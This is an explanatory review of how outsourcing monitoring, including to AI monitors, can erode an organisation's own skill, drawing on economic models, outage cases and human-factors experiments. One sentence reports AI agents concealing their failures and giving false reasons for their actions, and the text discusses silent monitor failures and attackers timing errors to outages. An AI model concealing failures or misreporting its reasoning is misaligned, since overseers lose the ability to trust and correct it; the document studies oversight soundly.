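# Outsourced monitoring and the erosion of in-house understanding

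## What is delegated when monitoring is outsourced, and what can be lost

In outsourced monitoring, one organisation, the client, pays another, the provider, to watch its computer networks, software or patients for signs of trouble. Clients do this because watching is tedious and has to go on all night, and because a specialist firm with hundreds of customers may well see more attacks in a month than a hospital's own IT staff see in years.

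A client's in-house understanding is what its own staff know about how their system works, what normal looks like and how it fails. Staff gain part of this knowledge by monitoring the system themselves. If they stop, they may get worse at noticing failures, and they are worst placed to notice a failure in the monitoring itself. Researchers have not yet followed the whole sequence in a single study, from the decision to delegate, through a loss of ability, to a missed failure. They have studied the steps separately, some much better than others.

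### What clients hand over

Managed security is the clearest case. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/37* (2025) defines a managed security service as one that carries out, or helps with, a customer's management of cybersecurity risk, including incident handling, security audits and penetration testing (hired attackers probing for weaknesses). A team called a security operations centre usually monitors the organisation's computer systems for attacks. *Building a Security Operations Centre (SOC)*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives this team the job of limiting the damage from attacks that get past the preventive defences.

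Monitoring starts with logs, which are running records of events such as account sign-ins. A software tool correlates the logs, checks them against rules, and produces alerts for analysts to sort through. The NCSC notes that these analysts are often on a separate team from the people who run the systems, so some distance between the two jobs exists even before monitoring is outsourced.

Outsourcing IT delegates more, because the provider runs the system and also reports on its health. A client that rents its email or records system from a cloud company depends on that company to keep the system working and to admit when it fails.

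Clinical decision support is software that alerts or advises clinicians about a particular patient. JD Supra's legal commentary *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* lists safety alerts, recommended orders and preventive care reminders among its forms. In the United States, much of it now relies on prediction. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their electronic records, according to ASTP, the federal health technology office. Most of those hospitals bought at least some of their predictive AI from outside, with 80% using models from their records vendor, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?*

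An AI monitor is an AI system that looks for faults, attacks, disease or misconduct and raises alerts. It is best thought of as a new kind of provider. It may be part of any of the arrangements above, sorting alerts for a security firm or reading test results on a ward, and it may also watch other AI systems. It differs from a human provider in ways that matter to a client. An update can change what it catches overnight, and it may give a fluent but wrong answer when the client asks it to account for itself. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites work in which AI agents concealed their own failures or gave reasons that had not driven their actions.

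### One hospital, three kinds of watching

At a hypothetical mid-sized hospital, a security firm watches the network, a software company hosts the patient records, and an alert program checks for early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

| Area | Who has the raw data | What hospital staff normally see | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | The security firm's analysts and tools | The alerts that analysts pass on, and a monthly summary | The firm, for routine blocking; the hospital's IT lead, for anything that would cut off a ward |
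| Patient records system | The hosting company | A status page and fault notices | The company, for repairs; hospital managers, for switching to paper |
| Patients at risk of sepsis | The alert program, and any nurse or doctor who opens the chart or walks to the bed | A warning beside the patient's name | The doctor in charge |

The IT lead has the hardest job here, because they may have to decide at three in the morning whether to disconnect a ward based on an alert, without having seen the events behind it or the hundred other alerts that the firm's analysts closed as harmless. If the firm puts an AI monitor in front of those analysts, even they see only some of the events.

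The doctor is better off because the patient is still there to examine, but there may not be time to do so. The US Food and Drug Administration's current policy, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), exempts some decision software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's advice. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency thinks software for time-critical decisions might not allow such a review. The agency has not settled which decisions are time-critical, but a sepsis warning looks like a strong candidate.

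### Five losses

An organization that outsources monitoring can lose at least five different things, which people who worry about outsourcing tend to lump together as "expertise." These can be lost at different speeds, and a remedy for one loss may do nothing for another.

Attention is lost fastest. A nurse who knows that a program is looking for sepsis may look less hard for it herself. Psychologists call it automation bias when people follow a machine's wrong advice or miss what it fails to flag, and complacency when they check a usually reliable machine less than its real error rate warrants. Neither implies that the nurse has forgotten anything. If the hospital switches the program off and tells her, her old performance may return the same day.

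Skill erosion, the gradual loss of an ability that a person no longer practises, would not reverse like that. The same nurse, trying just as hard, would do worse than she did two years earlier. The two are hard to tell apart from outside, which is one reason to be cautious about the finding that doctors detected fewer growths in unaided colonoscopies after their clinics introduced AI.

Newly qualified staff who join the hospital after the alert program arrives may never learn to recognise a deteriorating patient without it. Before-and-after tests of individuals would not show this, because these staff never had the skill to lose, but a comparison between cohorts could. Mitchell and colleagues make this point about people who learn a trade with AI agents and never build the foundations for expert judgement.

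The hospital also loses knowledge when staff leave. If the only engineer who knows why the radiology server restarts every Sunday retires or moves to the security firm, the hospital immediately understands less about its systems, although nobody's skill has changed. Recovering that understanding can be slow. A practitioner who wrote the book *Outsourcing Information Security* warns, in a piece for ISACA, a professional association in IT audit and security, that rebuilding lost in-house abilities may be very costly and sometimes close to technically impossible. This is the practitioner's judgement, given without figures.

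An organisation that outsources monitoring can also lose the ability to judge whether the provider is doing its job. *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), uses the term "intelligent customer" for an organisation that can tell when it needs work done, specify it, supervise it, and evaluate the result before accepting it. A nuclear operator that hires contractors to write a safety case, the documented argument that its plant is safe, need not be able to carry out the detailed analysis itself, but it must know enough to check the method, data and assumptions, understand the limits of the analysis, and challenge it. ONR also tells its inspectors to look for posts where a single person holds the capability, and for decline over time in operators that contract out much of their technical work.

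This last ability matters most when the provider is at fault, and clients do sometimes use it. In 2023, hackers with suspected state backing broke into Microsoft's hosted email service and took more than 60,000 emails from the US State Department. Federal officials found the intrusion in their own logs and alerted Microsoft, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Hospitals seem to check their AI models less consistently. Healthcare Dive reports that in 2024, 82% of hospitals using predictive AI had evaluated it for accuracy and 79% had evaluated or monitored it after it went live. But ASTP adds that fewer did so for all or most of their models.

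### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why delegation should cause such losses. It deals mainly with chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from the cockpit. Bainbridge, a psychologist, started from the tasks that designers leave to people. Designers automate whatever they can specify, which leaves the operator to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

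Taking over control of a process requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. Diagnosis suffers too, because people readily retrieve only the knowledge they use often, and they acquire this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing the result. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Manual operators used to come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator just summoned by an alarm has not had that time. Yet an emergency, being unusual, requires more skill than a normal day.

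Monitoring is no easier. Vigilance experiments had shown that even motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for much more than half an hour when little is happening. Designers therefore add an automatic alarm, which led Bainbridge to ask "who notices when the alarm system is not working properly"? Making operators write down readings does not help much, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. And where a computer decides faster and on more variables than a person can, nobody can check its decisions step by step in real time. The operator can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable, even though the computer took over because human judgement was not good enough.

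The first generation of monitors may do well because they used to run the plant by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. Early success is therefore weak evidence of how well outsourced monitoring will work in year fifteen. The most reliable systems may also need the most spending on training, because they give people the least practice. That spending is hard to justify to a finance director who bought the system to save money, especially since a client that expects a better monitor to catch more has less reason to pay for its own checking.

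Bainbridge reasoned from studies of operators and pilots and did not test outsourcing, so it is unclear how far the argument carries over. Reading security logs, for example, requires nothing close to the fine timing of operating a valve by hand. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) reviews 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* and finds the same themes: people come to rely on the system, lose knowledge of the process through inactivity, and struggle to respond when the technology fails. But it cautions that this research leans towards physical control tasks, often in emergencies, and treats its relevance to office work as an open question. Bainbridge's point about losing knowledge seems to carry over better than the point about losing manual skill. In one respect outsourcing is the harder case, because the hospital's IT lead does not have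 the monitoring displays that Bainbridge's operators had in front of them.

### Detection with and without the monitor

Whether a client has lost anything depends on which of two measures is used, because one can fall while the other rises. Unaided detection is the share of failures that people catch without the monitor's help, and joint detection is the share that people and the monitor catch together.

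Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 faults occur in a year and the hospital's staff alone would catch 60. A monitor arrives that catches 90. If the staff still catch 60% of whatever it misses, they add 6, and joint detection is 96. Now let their unaided detection sink to 20%. They add only 2, and joint detection is 92. The hospital is still far safer than it was with no monitor, and its managers could reasonably call the purchase a success. On a day when the monitor is down, though, the staff catch one fault in five where they used to catch three. (The sum also assumes that the monitor's misses are no harder for people than other faults. If they are harder, the staff add less in both cases.)

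Measuring either figure requires knowing how many faults there were, so researchers often plant known faults, called seeded errors, in a test to see whether people or monitors catch them. They also have to account for false alarms, because a checker can catch every error by flagging every case. The sensitivity index, written d′, measures how well a checker separates real errors from harmless cases, whatever the threshold for raising an alarm. It is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, after converting each to a position on the standard normal curve. A checker who flags 84% of real errors and 16% of harmless cases has a d′ of about 2. One who flags 93% and 31% has about the same d′, since this checker raises alarms more readily but is no better at telling real errors from harmless cases.

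### When the monitor fails

A recognised interruption is a period in which the monitor is unavailable or unreliable and the client knows it. On 29 May 2025, a software flaw at the security company SentinelOne deleted network routes in its platform. SentinelOne (2025) reported that its software on customers' machines kept protecting them, but that customers could not log in to the console where they see and manage threats, and that its managed response services also lost visibility. Axios' *SentinelOne says services restored after hours-long outage* (2025) described security teams as "effectively flying blind". Console access came back after about six and a half hours. Until then, clients could cover part of the gap only if they had people who could read logs from other sources.

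Even this interruption was not obvious to everyone at once. The routes vanished at 13:37 UTC, customers began reporting trouble at 13:55, the first notice appeared on the customer portal at 14:50, and an email to all customers followed only at 18:27. A customer with no reason to open the console that afternoon could have gone nearly five hours without knowing.

In a silent failure, a monitor stops detecting something and nobody tells the client. In September 2024, for example, a bug in Microsoft's internal monitoring agents left gaps in customers' security logs. The malfunction lasted from 2 to 19 September, according to a customer notice seen by Business Insider. Techzine reports that Microsoft began investigating on 6 September and did not fully fix the problem until 30 September. The affected products included Sentinel, which clients use to watch for attacks. Microsoft said that the logs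 were only partly incomplete and that it had told all affected customers. But the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two that had not been notified, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

To a client, missing logs look like a quiet week. To suspect a problem, someone has to know that a Tuesday morning normally brings four thousand sign-ins and be able to see that today there were nine hundred. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously" for this reason. People who know that monitoring has been interrupted can watch more closely themselves, but during a silent failure they keep to the level of attention that seemed enough when the monitor was working.

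### Clients with little to lose

This loss assumes that the client understood its systems to begin with, and many never did. The European Union regulation describes small firms and local authorities as short of capacity and resources yet more prone to breaches, in a labour market that also lacks skilled security staff. *Security operations and management* (2015), a piece of British government guidance, suggested that an organisation without the expertise, facilities or budget to build its own monitoring might do better to buy it. If a clinic's only technician has never read a log, the clinic will detect almost no intrusions on its own. A provider that catches half of them is then pure gain, because the clinic has almost no in-house understanding to lose.

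That objection is strong for small clients buying security. It is weaker for doctors and nurses, who arrive with years of training, and for large organisations that close a working team to buy a service. Becker's Hospital Review reports that 86% of American hospitals belonging to a larger system use predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent ones, so the heaviest users may well be those with the most in-house understanding to lose. A small clinic still has to choose a provider and decide whether to believe its reports. Europe addresses this with certification, which lets clients who cannot judge a provider themselves rely on an outside assessor's judgement.

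## Formal models: why a better monitor can leave a weaker client

Suppose a hospital's own staff catch 80% of the failures on its network. The hospital hires a security firm that catches 95%, and the staff stop looking. The hospital now misses 5% of failures instead of 20% while the service works, but it misses all of them when the service goes down without the hospital noticing.

Let f be the share of the time that the service is silently out. The hospital's overall miss rate is then f + 0.05(1 − f). Setting this equal to the old miss rate of 0.20 gives f = 0.15/0.95, or about 16%. So on average, the hospital is better off with the firm unless the service is silently out for more than about 58 days a year. By comparison, the partial gap in Microsoft's security logs in September 2024 lasted just under 5% of a year.

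This calculation assumes that failures arrive at a constant rate and that each does the same harm, which may understate the harm from outages. An update that stops the monitor from detecting failures may also break other things, and an attacker who learns of a gap in monitoring will use it. If failures are five times as frequent during outages, the break-even share falls to 3.6%, or 13 days a year. A total outage as long as Microsoft's partial one would then more than cancel the gain.

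The calculation also assumes that the staff stop looking altogether. If they still catch 40% of failures, including 40% of those the firm misses, the break-even share rises to about 30%. If the hospital always knows when the service is out and its staff can immediately go back to catching 80%, there is no break-even point, because the hospital does at least as well as before every day.

That last case depends on the staff still being able to read the logs. A hospital can know that its monitor is down, tell everyone to watch the logs, and find that nobody understands them any more.

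### A client that lets its skill run down

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models a client in this position. Li Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In their model, the client's staff check work alongside an automated monitor. In each period the client decides how much to spend on practice and training, knowing that the monitor may break down and that skill fades if nobody maintains it.

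The model uses the sensitivity index, d′, and assumes that evidence from different sources adds up in squares:

d′² = baseline + staff skill + monitor

The baseline is what people with no special training can tell from simple tests and visible symptoms. The squared d′ values add because independent pieces of evidence combine like repeated measurements. The average of four equally good measurements has half the error of one, so doubling d′ takes four times the evidence.

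The client tolerates false alarms on 5% of harmless cases. The share of errors it detects is then Φ(d′ − 1.645), where Φ(x) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of x, and 5% of the area lies to the right of 1.645.

Take a client with a weak monitor, worth 2.25 on this scale. It maintains a staff skill of 5.12, and the baseline is 0.25. The total is 7.62, so d′ is 2.76, and Φ(1.115) gives a detection rate of 86.8%. When the monitor fails, its 2.25 drops out. That leaves 5.37, a d′ of 2.32, and a detection rate of 74.9%. (The published figure is 75.0%, from an unrounded skill level.)

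A second client has a much stronger monitor, worth 16, and maintains a staff skill of only 0.48. With the same baseline, its total is 16.73 and its d′ is 4.09, so it detects 99.3% of errors. When the monitor fails, its total drops to 0.73, its d′ to 0.85, and its detection rate to 21.5%, not far above the 12.6% that untrained people would detect.

| Monitor's own d′² | Routine work kept for practice | Staff skill | Detection with monitor working | Detection when monitor first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
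|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| 6.25 | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| 16 | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These are outputs of a model whose parameters Gan and Gan chose for illustration. Nobody has measured them in a real organisation. Each row describes a client whose monitor fails at the worst time, after it has been working for a long time.

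Although the client foresees the loss of skill and bears all the harm from missed errors, it lets its skill fall so far because, with a strong monitor, skill barely improves detection on an ordinary day. By the same formula, the strong monitor and the baseline would detect 99.1% of errors with no skilled staff. Adding a skill of 5.12 would raise that to 99.9%. With the weak monitor, the same skill raises detection from 47.5% to 86.8%. The upkeep is the same in both cases, since 15% of skill fades every period and the client has to replace it.

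The zero in the practice column results from how Gan and Gan set the costs. Practice means doing routine work by hand, which is slower than letting the automation do it. A little training is cheaper than practice, but each further unit costs more than the last. A client that needs less skill therefore gives up practice first and keeps some of the cheap training. With different costs, it might keep some practice, but the total would still fall.

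### Why the better monitor still wins on average

The client with the strong monitor misses 8.8% of errors over the long run, compared with 15.0% for the client with the weak one. During interruptions, however, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the other client.

The monitor in this illustration is down a fifth of the time, in spells that last about eight periods. With the strong monitor, the client misses 0.7% of errors while the monitor works and 41.3% while it is down, for an average of 8.8% weighted by time. With the weak monitor, the client misses about 13% and 23.0%, for an average of 15.0%. The strong monitor can therefore leave the client better off overall despite the outages, because the client misses far fewer errors while the monitor works.

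Like the hospital calculation, this assumes that errors arrive at a constant rate. If the detection rates stayed the same but errors came nearly three times as often during interruptions, the strong monitor would lose its advantage. An attacker can time errors to coincide with interruptions. Gan and Gan point out that the client with the strong monitor misses 78.5% of errors when an interruption begins after a long working period, and that a strategic attacker would choose this moment.

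The length of each interruption matters as well as the total downtime. A monitor that fails often and briefly can have the same average uptime as one that runs for years and then stays down for weeks. When interruptions are long, a first unit of skill is worth less to the client while the monitor works and more once it has failed. In the illustration with the middle monitor, the values are 1.98 and 4.38, compared with 2.46 in both states when interruptions do not persist. The client therefore has the most reason to train its staff once the monitor has failed, just after the training would have been useful.

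Many clients also bear only part of the harm from the errors they miss, because much of it falls on patients or customers. With the middle monitor, a client that bears 30% of the harm maintains a skill of 0.57, compared with 2.46 for a client that bears all of it. When the monitor first fails, the client that bears 30% detects 23% of errors instead of 50%.

When its monitor goes down, a client can immediately catch more errors by accepting more false alarms. If the client with the strong monitor lets its false-alarm rate rise from 5% to 20%, it detects 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%. A hospital might be able to tolerate the many pointless phone calls this would cause for a day or two.

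All of this concerns recognised interruptions. The client begins rebuilding its skill at once, which is why detection in the bottom row of the table climbs from 21.5% to 62.6% in five periods. In a silent failure nobody would begin rebuilding, and detection would stay near the bottom. It might well be below 21.5%, because the staff would take the monitor's silence as a sign that nothing was wrong. (The tests that Gan and Gan propose for measuring staff skill could also expose a silent failure.)

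### When a better monitor makes skill more valuable

The result depends on staff skill and the monitor being substitutes. That is, a better monitor must reduce the number of extra errors that an additional unit of skill would catch. Write a for the threshold that the false-alarm limit sets, which is 1.645 at a limit of 5%. The two are substitutes when

d′² − a·d′ + 1 > 0

This condition always holds if a is below 2, which means a false-alarm rate above about 2.3%. It can fail under a stricter limit. With a 1% limit, a is 2.326 and the condition fails for any d′ between 0.57 and 1.76, where the client detects between 3.9% and 28.5% of errors.

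In that range, the client's threshold for raising an alarm is so high that most real errors fall below it. Each small increase in evidence moves these errors closer to the threshold, so the next increase pushes more of them over it than the last did. A better monitor here makes staff skill more valuable, and a client might sensibly hire more analysts after buying one.

This exception could matter in network security, where false-alarm limits have to be strict. A tool that screened a million sign-ins a day with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise 50,000 false alarms. But the exception only helps clients whose monitors are poor. Gan and Gan prove that if the working monitor detects at least half of the errors using only the baseline evidence, improving it never leads the client to invest more in skill, however strict the limit.

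The adding-up formula is easier to doubt. If the staff and the monitor rely on the same faulty reference data, they will miss the same errors, and adding their evidence counts some of it twice. Conversely, part of an analyst's skill may lie in reading the monitor's output, such as knowing that a certain alert at 2 a.m. is always caused by the backup job. A monitor that produces richer output might then need better analysts. Gan and Gan acknowledge both possibilities. They also leave out automation bias, so the staff in their model give the monitor's evidence the weight it deserves, which real people often don't.

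### Paying people to look

In this model, the client gets the checking it pays for, but a real employer usually cannot see how carefully someone checked. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that this hidden effort makes checking more expensive as AI becomes more reliable. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

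In a simple example, a careful check takes effort that the reviewer values at $1 and catches 80% of the AI's errors. The employer pays the reviewer a bonus for each case that turns out right. Careful checking changes the result only when the AI has made an error. If the AI errs in 10% of cases, checking raises the reviewer's chance of a bonus by 8 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $12.50 to be worth the effort. If the AI errs in 1% of cases, the bonus has to be at least $125, and at 0.1% it has to be at least $1,250. Almost every case then turns out right, so the employer pays this larger bonus on almost every case.

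Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version. If reviewers are indifferent to risk and their pay rises in proportion to their accuracy, the pay needed to sustain any given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. A more elaborate scheme, such as a large bonus for a perfect month, might slow this growth to roughly the logarithm of 1/p. But as long as pay depends only on accuracy, the required pay still grows without limit as the AI improves. Their model assumes that pay cannot be negative, so an employer cannot fine reviewers more than it pays them.

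To solve this problem, Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they catch, rather than paying for overall accuracy. In the example above, if one case in twenty contains a planted error, a $25 bonus for each catch makes careful checking worthwhile. The bonuses cost the employer about $1 a case, however rarely the AI itself errs. The scheme works only if reviewers cannot tell the planted errors from the AI's own.

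Bastani and Cachon suggest that employers may respond in less healthy ways, such as putting off adopting better AI, dropping the human check and accepting occasional failures, or preferring a less reliable system because it keeps people alert. The economist Susan Athey reached a similar conclusion in an earlier model, described in Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI*. If human effort is essential and hard to reward, the best design may be one whose results people dislike, because they will then pay attention so they can overrule it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that workers may misjudge how capable the AI is and so put their effort in the wrong places.

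The model's dollar figures don't carry over to a ward or a security team, where nobody earns a bonus per case, but the proportions may. A nurse who checks warnings because she wants to prevent mistakes has a tenth as much reason to check each one if mistakes become ten times rarer. Habit, a sense of duty and the knowledge that a supervisor might be watching need not weaken in the same way. Knowledge at Wharton asserts that professional norms alone will not keep people attentive when AI rarely fails, but testing that claim requires experiments, because the model assumes that people respond only to incentives.

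### Fallback skill as an investment

People can put as much effort into monitoring as before and still become worse at spotting problems. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) treats this ability as something a firm invests in. The firm chooses how much work to route through a worker who is less productive than the AI. Routing more work through the worker lowers output now but makes the worker more skilled later, when the AI fails and the work has to be done by hand.

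The model distinguishes an AI's capability, which is how good its output is when it works, from its reliability, which is how often it works. If a firm's workers cannot leave for another employer, greater future reliability reduces investment in their skill, because the firm will need to fall back on them less often. Greater future capability has no effect on that investment, because in this model workers' skill affects future output only when the AI is off.

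Gan and Gan's model differs most from the previous one in that staff also catch errors while the monitor is working. A more accurate monitor therefore makes their skill less valuable, even if the monitor breaks down as often as before. A real AI monitor may become both more accurate and more reliable, which would give the client two reasons to let that skill decline.

Reliability also makes skill harder to maintain. In Singh and colleagues' model, workers learn partly from the cases where the AI fails, so they learn less as failures become rarer. To hold skill steady, the firm has to keep workers engaged in a share of the work equal to

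γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the AI's failure rate, γ is the rate at which skill erodes, and φ is the rate at which workers learn. With the values from one of the paper's illustrations (γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5), the share is 57% when the AI fails 45% of the time and 92% when it fails 5% of the time. This illustrates Bainbridge's point that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training.

The 92% figure seems implausibly high, and it depends heavily on the assumption that people learn nothing from checking correct output. *The Institutional Window* (2026), which builds on this model, relaxes that assumption and shows that the required share still rises with reliability unless people learn exactly as much from checking a correct output as from diagnosing a failure. But the effect can be much smaller. If they learn half as much, the same parameter values give a required share of 45% when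 the AI fails 45% of the time and 53% when it fails 5% of the time. This milder version seems more plausible for security work, because an analyst who works out why each alert is harmless is surely learning something about what normal looks like.

When staff can leave, competition for them also affects whom a firm trains. Singh and colleagues find that firms that cannot compete on pay may compete by offering jobs that build skill, which gives them more reason to invest in workers who are already good. Without this competition, a firm spends most on the least skilled, who are the cheapest to bring up to a useful standard. A client that outsources all its interesting security work may struggle to keep the one engineer who could have judged the provider.

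### Losing skill on purpose

In *The Augmentation Trap*, Caosun and Aral (2026) find that better foresight would not always prevent the loss. In their model, a worker's skill drifts towards a level set by how much of the work they do without AI, so someone who uses AI for half of the work ends up with half of their potential skill.

A sensible person can choose this, as an example shows. Suppose an AI tool helps beginners and experts equally, and the parameters match one of the paper's illustrations, with skill fading at a rate of 0.3 a year and a discount rate of 10% a year. If the tool's own productivity is in the middle of the range that Caosun and Aral identify as risky, the best policy is to use it for an eighth of the work. Output rises by 11% at once, but skill then declines slowly. After about seven years output drops below its original level, and it eventually settles 1.6% below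 that level. The decision-maker foresees all of this and still adopts the tool, because seven years of higher output now matter more to them than a small permanent loss later.

This is not obviously a mistake, but it becomes one, at least for the worker, when someone with a shorter horizon makes the decision. In another of the paper's examples, a manager who expects to stay for three years uses the AI nearly twice as much as a worker planning a ten-year career would, and the worker ends up 14% less skilled. If their horizons differ enough, the worker is worse off than without the AI, which is what the paper's title refers to. A client's managers may face the same temptation when they sign a three-year monitoring contract.

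Beginners may fare worst. In the model, a workforce can split into two groups when the tool helps less skilled workers most. In one example, workers who start below a third of their potential rely on the tool more and more and lose all their skill, while those who start above that point use it little and reach their full potential. This fits the worry that newly qualified staff never learn to work without the monitor.

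The same split can occur when nobody plans ahead. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models people who rely on AI more when AI-assisted work appears to go better than their own. Small differences at the start can lead to very different levels of skill. A more capable AI can increase the range of starting points from which people end up with low skill, because delegation looks like a good idea for longer.

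Neither model is specifically about monitoring. Caosun and Aral measure general output, and a permanent loss of 1.6% would matter little to most firms. Losing the ability to notice a failed monitor could matter much more, because the harm is concentrated in a few bad days. Their model also assumes that using AI always reduces skill, which rules out tools that teach, and it leaves out new skills that people may gain from working with AI, such as judging its output.

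### A provider with little reason to look

In all these models the monitor does its best, but a human provider might not. In *Outsourcing Information Security* (a journal article, unrelated to the practitioner's book of that name), Cezar, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2014) study a client that pays one security firm both to prevent and to detect breaches, which was the usual arrangement when they wrote. They show that this arrangement gives the firm a strong reason to neglect detection.

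Finding a breach takes specialised effort, and a firm that finds one has also found evidence that its own prevention failed. For example, if a contract fines the firm $50,000 for each breach that comes to light, and the firm spends $10,000 on an extra search that finds a breach nobody would otherwise have noticed, it is $60,000 worse off. Meanwhile, the client takes the absence of reported breaches as a sign of good service.

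Cezar and colleagues find that hiring one firm for prevention and another for detection, as some security experts had recommended, can be worse than using a single firm. Splitting the work improves the incentive to detect, but it creates new conflicts between the client and the two firms. It also loses the benefit of having the same people do both jobs, since each job helps with the other. They propose a different contract that does better than either arrangement in several respects.

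Lee, Geng and Raghunathan (2013), in *Contracting Information Security in the Presence of Double Moral Hazard*, start from the fact that client and provider have to coordinate, and that each may be unable to see how much effort the other makes. After a breach, the provider can blame the client for not updating a server, and the client can blame the provider for not noticing.

The standard answer to hidden effort is to pay for results. *A Game Theoretic Economics Framework to understanding the Information Security outsourcing Market* finds that the best contract ties a security provider's pay to its performance in each period, whereas a flat fee would be best if the client could rely on the provider's effort. But a client that can no longer find breaches by itself cannot tell a provider that prevented them from one that missed them, so it would struggle to write or enforce such a contract.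 Losing in-house understanding could therefore make the provider worse as well as the client. Liability might help, because promising to pay for errors costs less for a provider with skilled staff. However, Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, finds that insurers who do not audit such providers do not widen the range of cases in which clients can use the promise to tell good providers from bad ones.

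This mechanism doesn't require any loss of skill. A client's detection could get worse within days of hiring a provider, because the provider has little reason to look for failures. The mechanism applies less clearly to an AI monitor, which does not pay fines. But the company that sells the monitor has an interest in how many failures come to light, particularly if it also sells the system being monitored.

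### What no model can supply

None of these models contains a measured rate of skill loss. In Gan and Gan's model, a client that does nothing to maintain its skill loses 15% of it each period, so half would be gone in a little over four periods. The model doesn't specify whether a period is a week or a year. Caosun and Aral measure time in years, and at their rate of 0.3, a worker needs 2.3 years of unassisted work to recover half of the lost skill. This rate is also illustrative.

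The conclusions depend heavily on how fast analysts lose skill once they stop reading logs. If they keep nearly all of it for a decade, a client can buy the best monitor and still have a good fallback for most of its staff's careers. If they lose half in four months, an annual exercise would come far too late. The rate probably also differs between tasks, so a figure for reading scans might not apply to reading sign-in logs.

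The models also cannot show how much of a decline in performance comes from lost skill and how much from reduced attention. Researchers can study attention in an afternoon with volunteers and a simulated monitor, but measuring skill loss requires testing people without their monitor over months or years and recording how much they practise between tests.

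## Controlled experiments: how people check when a machine is also checking

In an experiment, researchers can decide how often a monitor fails and record whether people notice. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) did this in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* with 24 adults and a simple flight simulation. Participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and switched pumps to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. They also supervised an automatic monitor that checked four gauges.

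A gauge drifted out of range sixteen times in every ten-minute block. If the automated monitor detected the fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected it. If the monitor missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the fault and press a key.

The researchers told all participants that the monitor was not completely reliable. For the first group, its reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for half of these people and 9 of the 16 for the other half. For the second group, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. People in the alternating group were soon catching more than 80% of the faults that the monitor missed, while those with a constant monitor caught about a third.

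Both monitors caught about 72% of faults on average. Together, people and the monitor caught about 94% with the alternating monitor and 81% with the constant one. People may therefore catch fewer of the faults a monitor misses when it performs the same way every week, as clients presumably want.

Oddly, people whose monitor always missed seven faults per block and people whose monitor always missed two did not differ significantly in the share of those missed faults they caught. But each subgroup had only about six people, so the experiment could have failed to detect a fairly large difference.

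For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the monitor off. People who had worked with the constant monitor improved but never reached the level of the alternating group, even though the two groups had done equally well by hand during practice. They had spent only 100 minutes with the monitor, which is too short a time to forget how to read a gauge, so a habit of looking elsewhere seems more likely to explain the gap.

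The participants had steering and fuel tasks as well as gauges to watch. In their 1993 journal article on this work, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh report that the gap between constant and alternating monitors opened after about 20 minutes. When people had only the gauges to watch, there was no gap and they detected failures very efficiently. The instructions had also told participants to focus on steering and fuel, so they neglected the gauges partly because they were doing as they were told. This makes it hard to say how much checking would have been right, and so how much of the shortfall to call complacency. Still, a hospital's IT lead is in much the same position, with a provider to watch the network and plenty of other work to do.

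In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, 24 young adults did three tasks by hand for ten minutes, had one of the tasks automated for ten minutes, and then took it back. They went through this cycle four times. Parasuraman and colleagues found no lasting drop in performance when people returned to manual control, so short spells of delegation may do no harm.

### Losing track of the system

A person can pay attention to a system and still not know what state it is in. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this in 1995 by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. When the program failed, people who had a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to make decisions. People who had kept more control over the task lost track of the situation less. The researchers attributed most of the loss of understanding to people switching from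 working on a problem to passively taking in information about it.

Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, compared ten ways of dividing a task between a person and a computer. Thirty students had to clear coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes drifted to its centre. In some trials, the automation cut out three times, for a minute each, and the student had to take over. While the automation was working, students cleared the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer helped carry it out.

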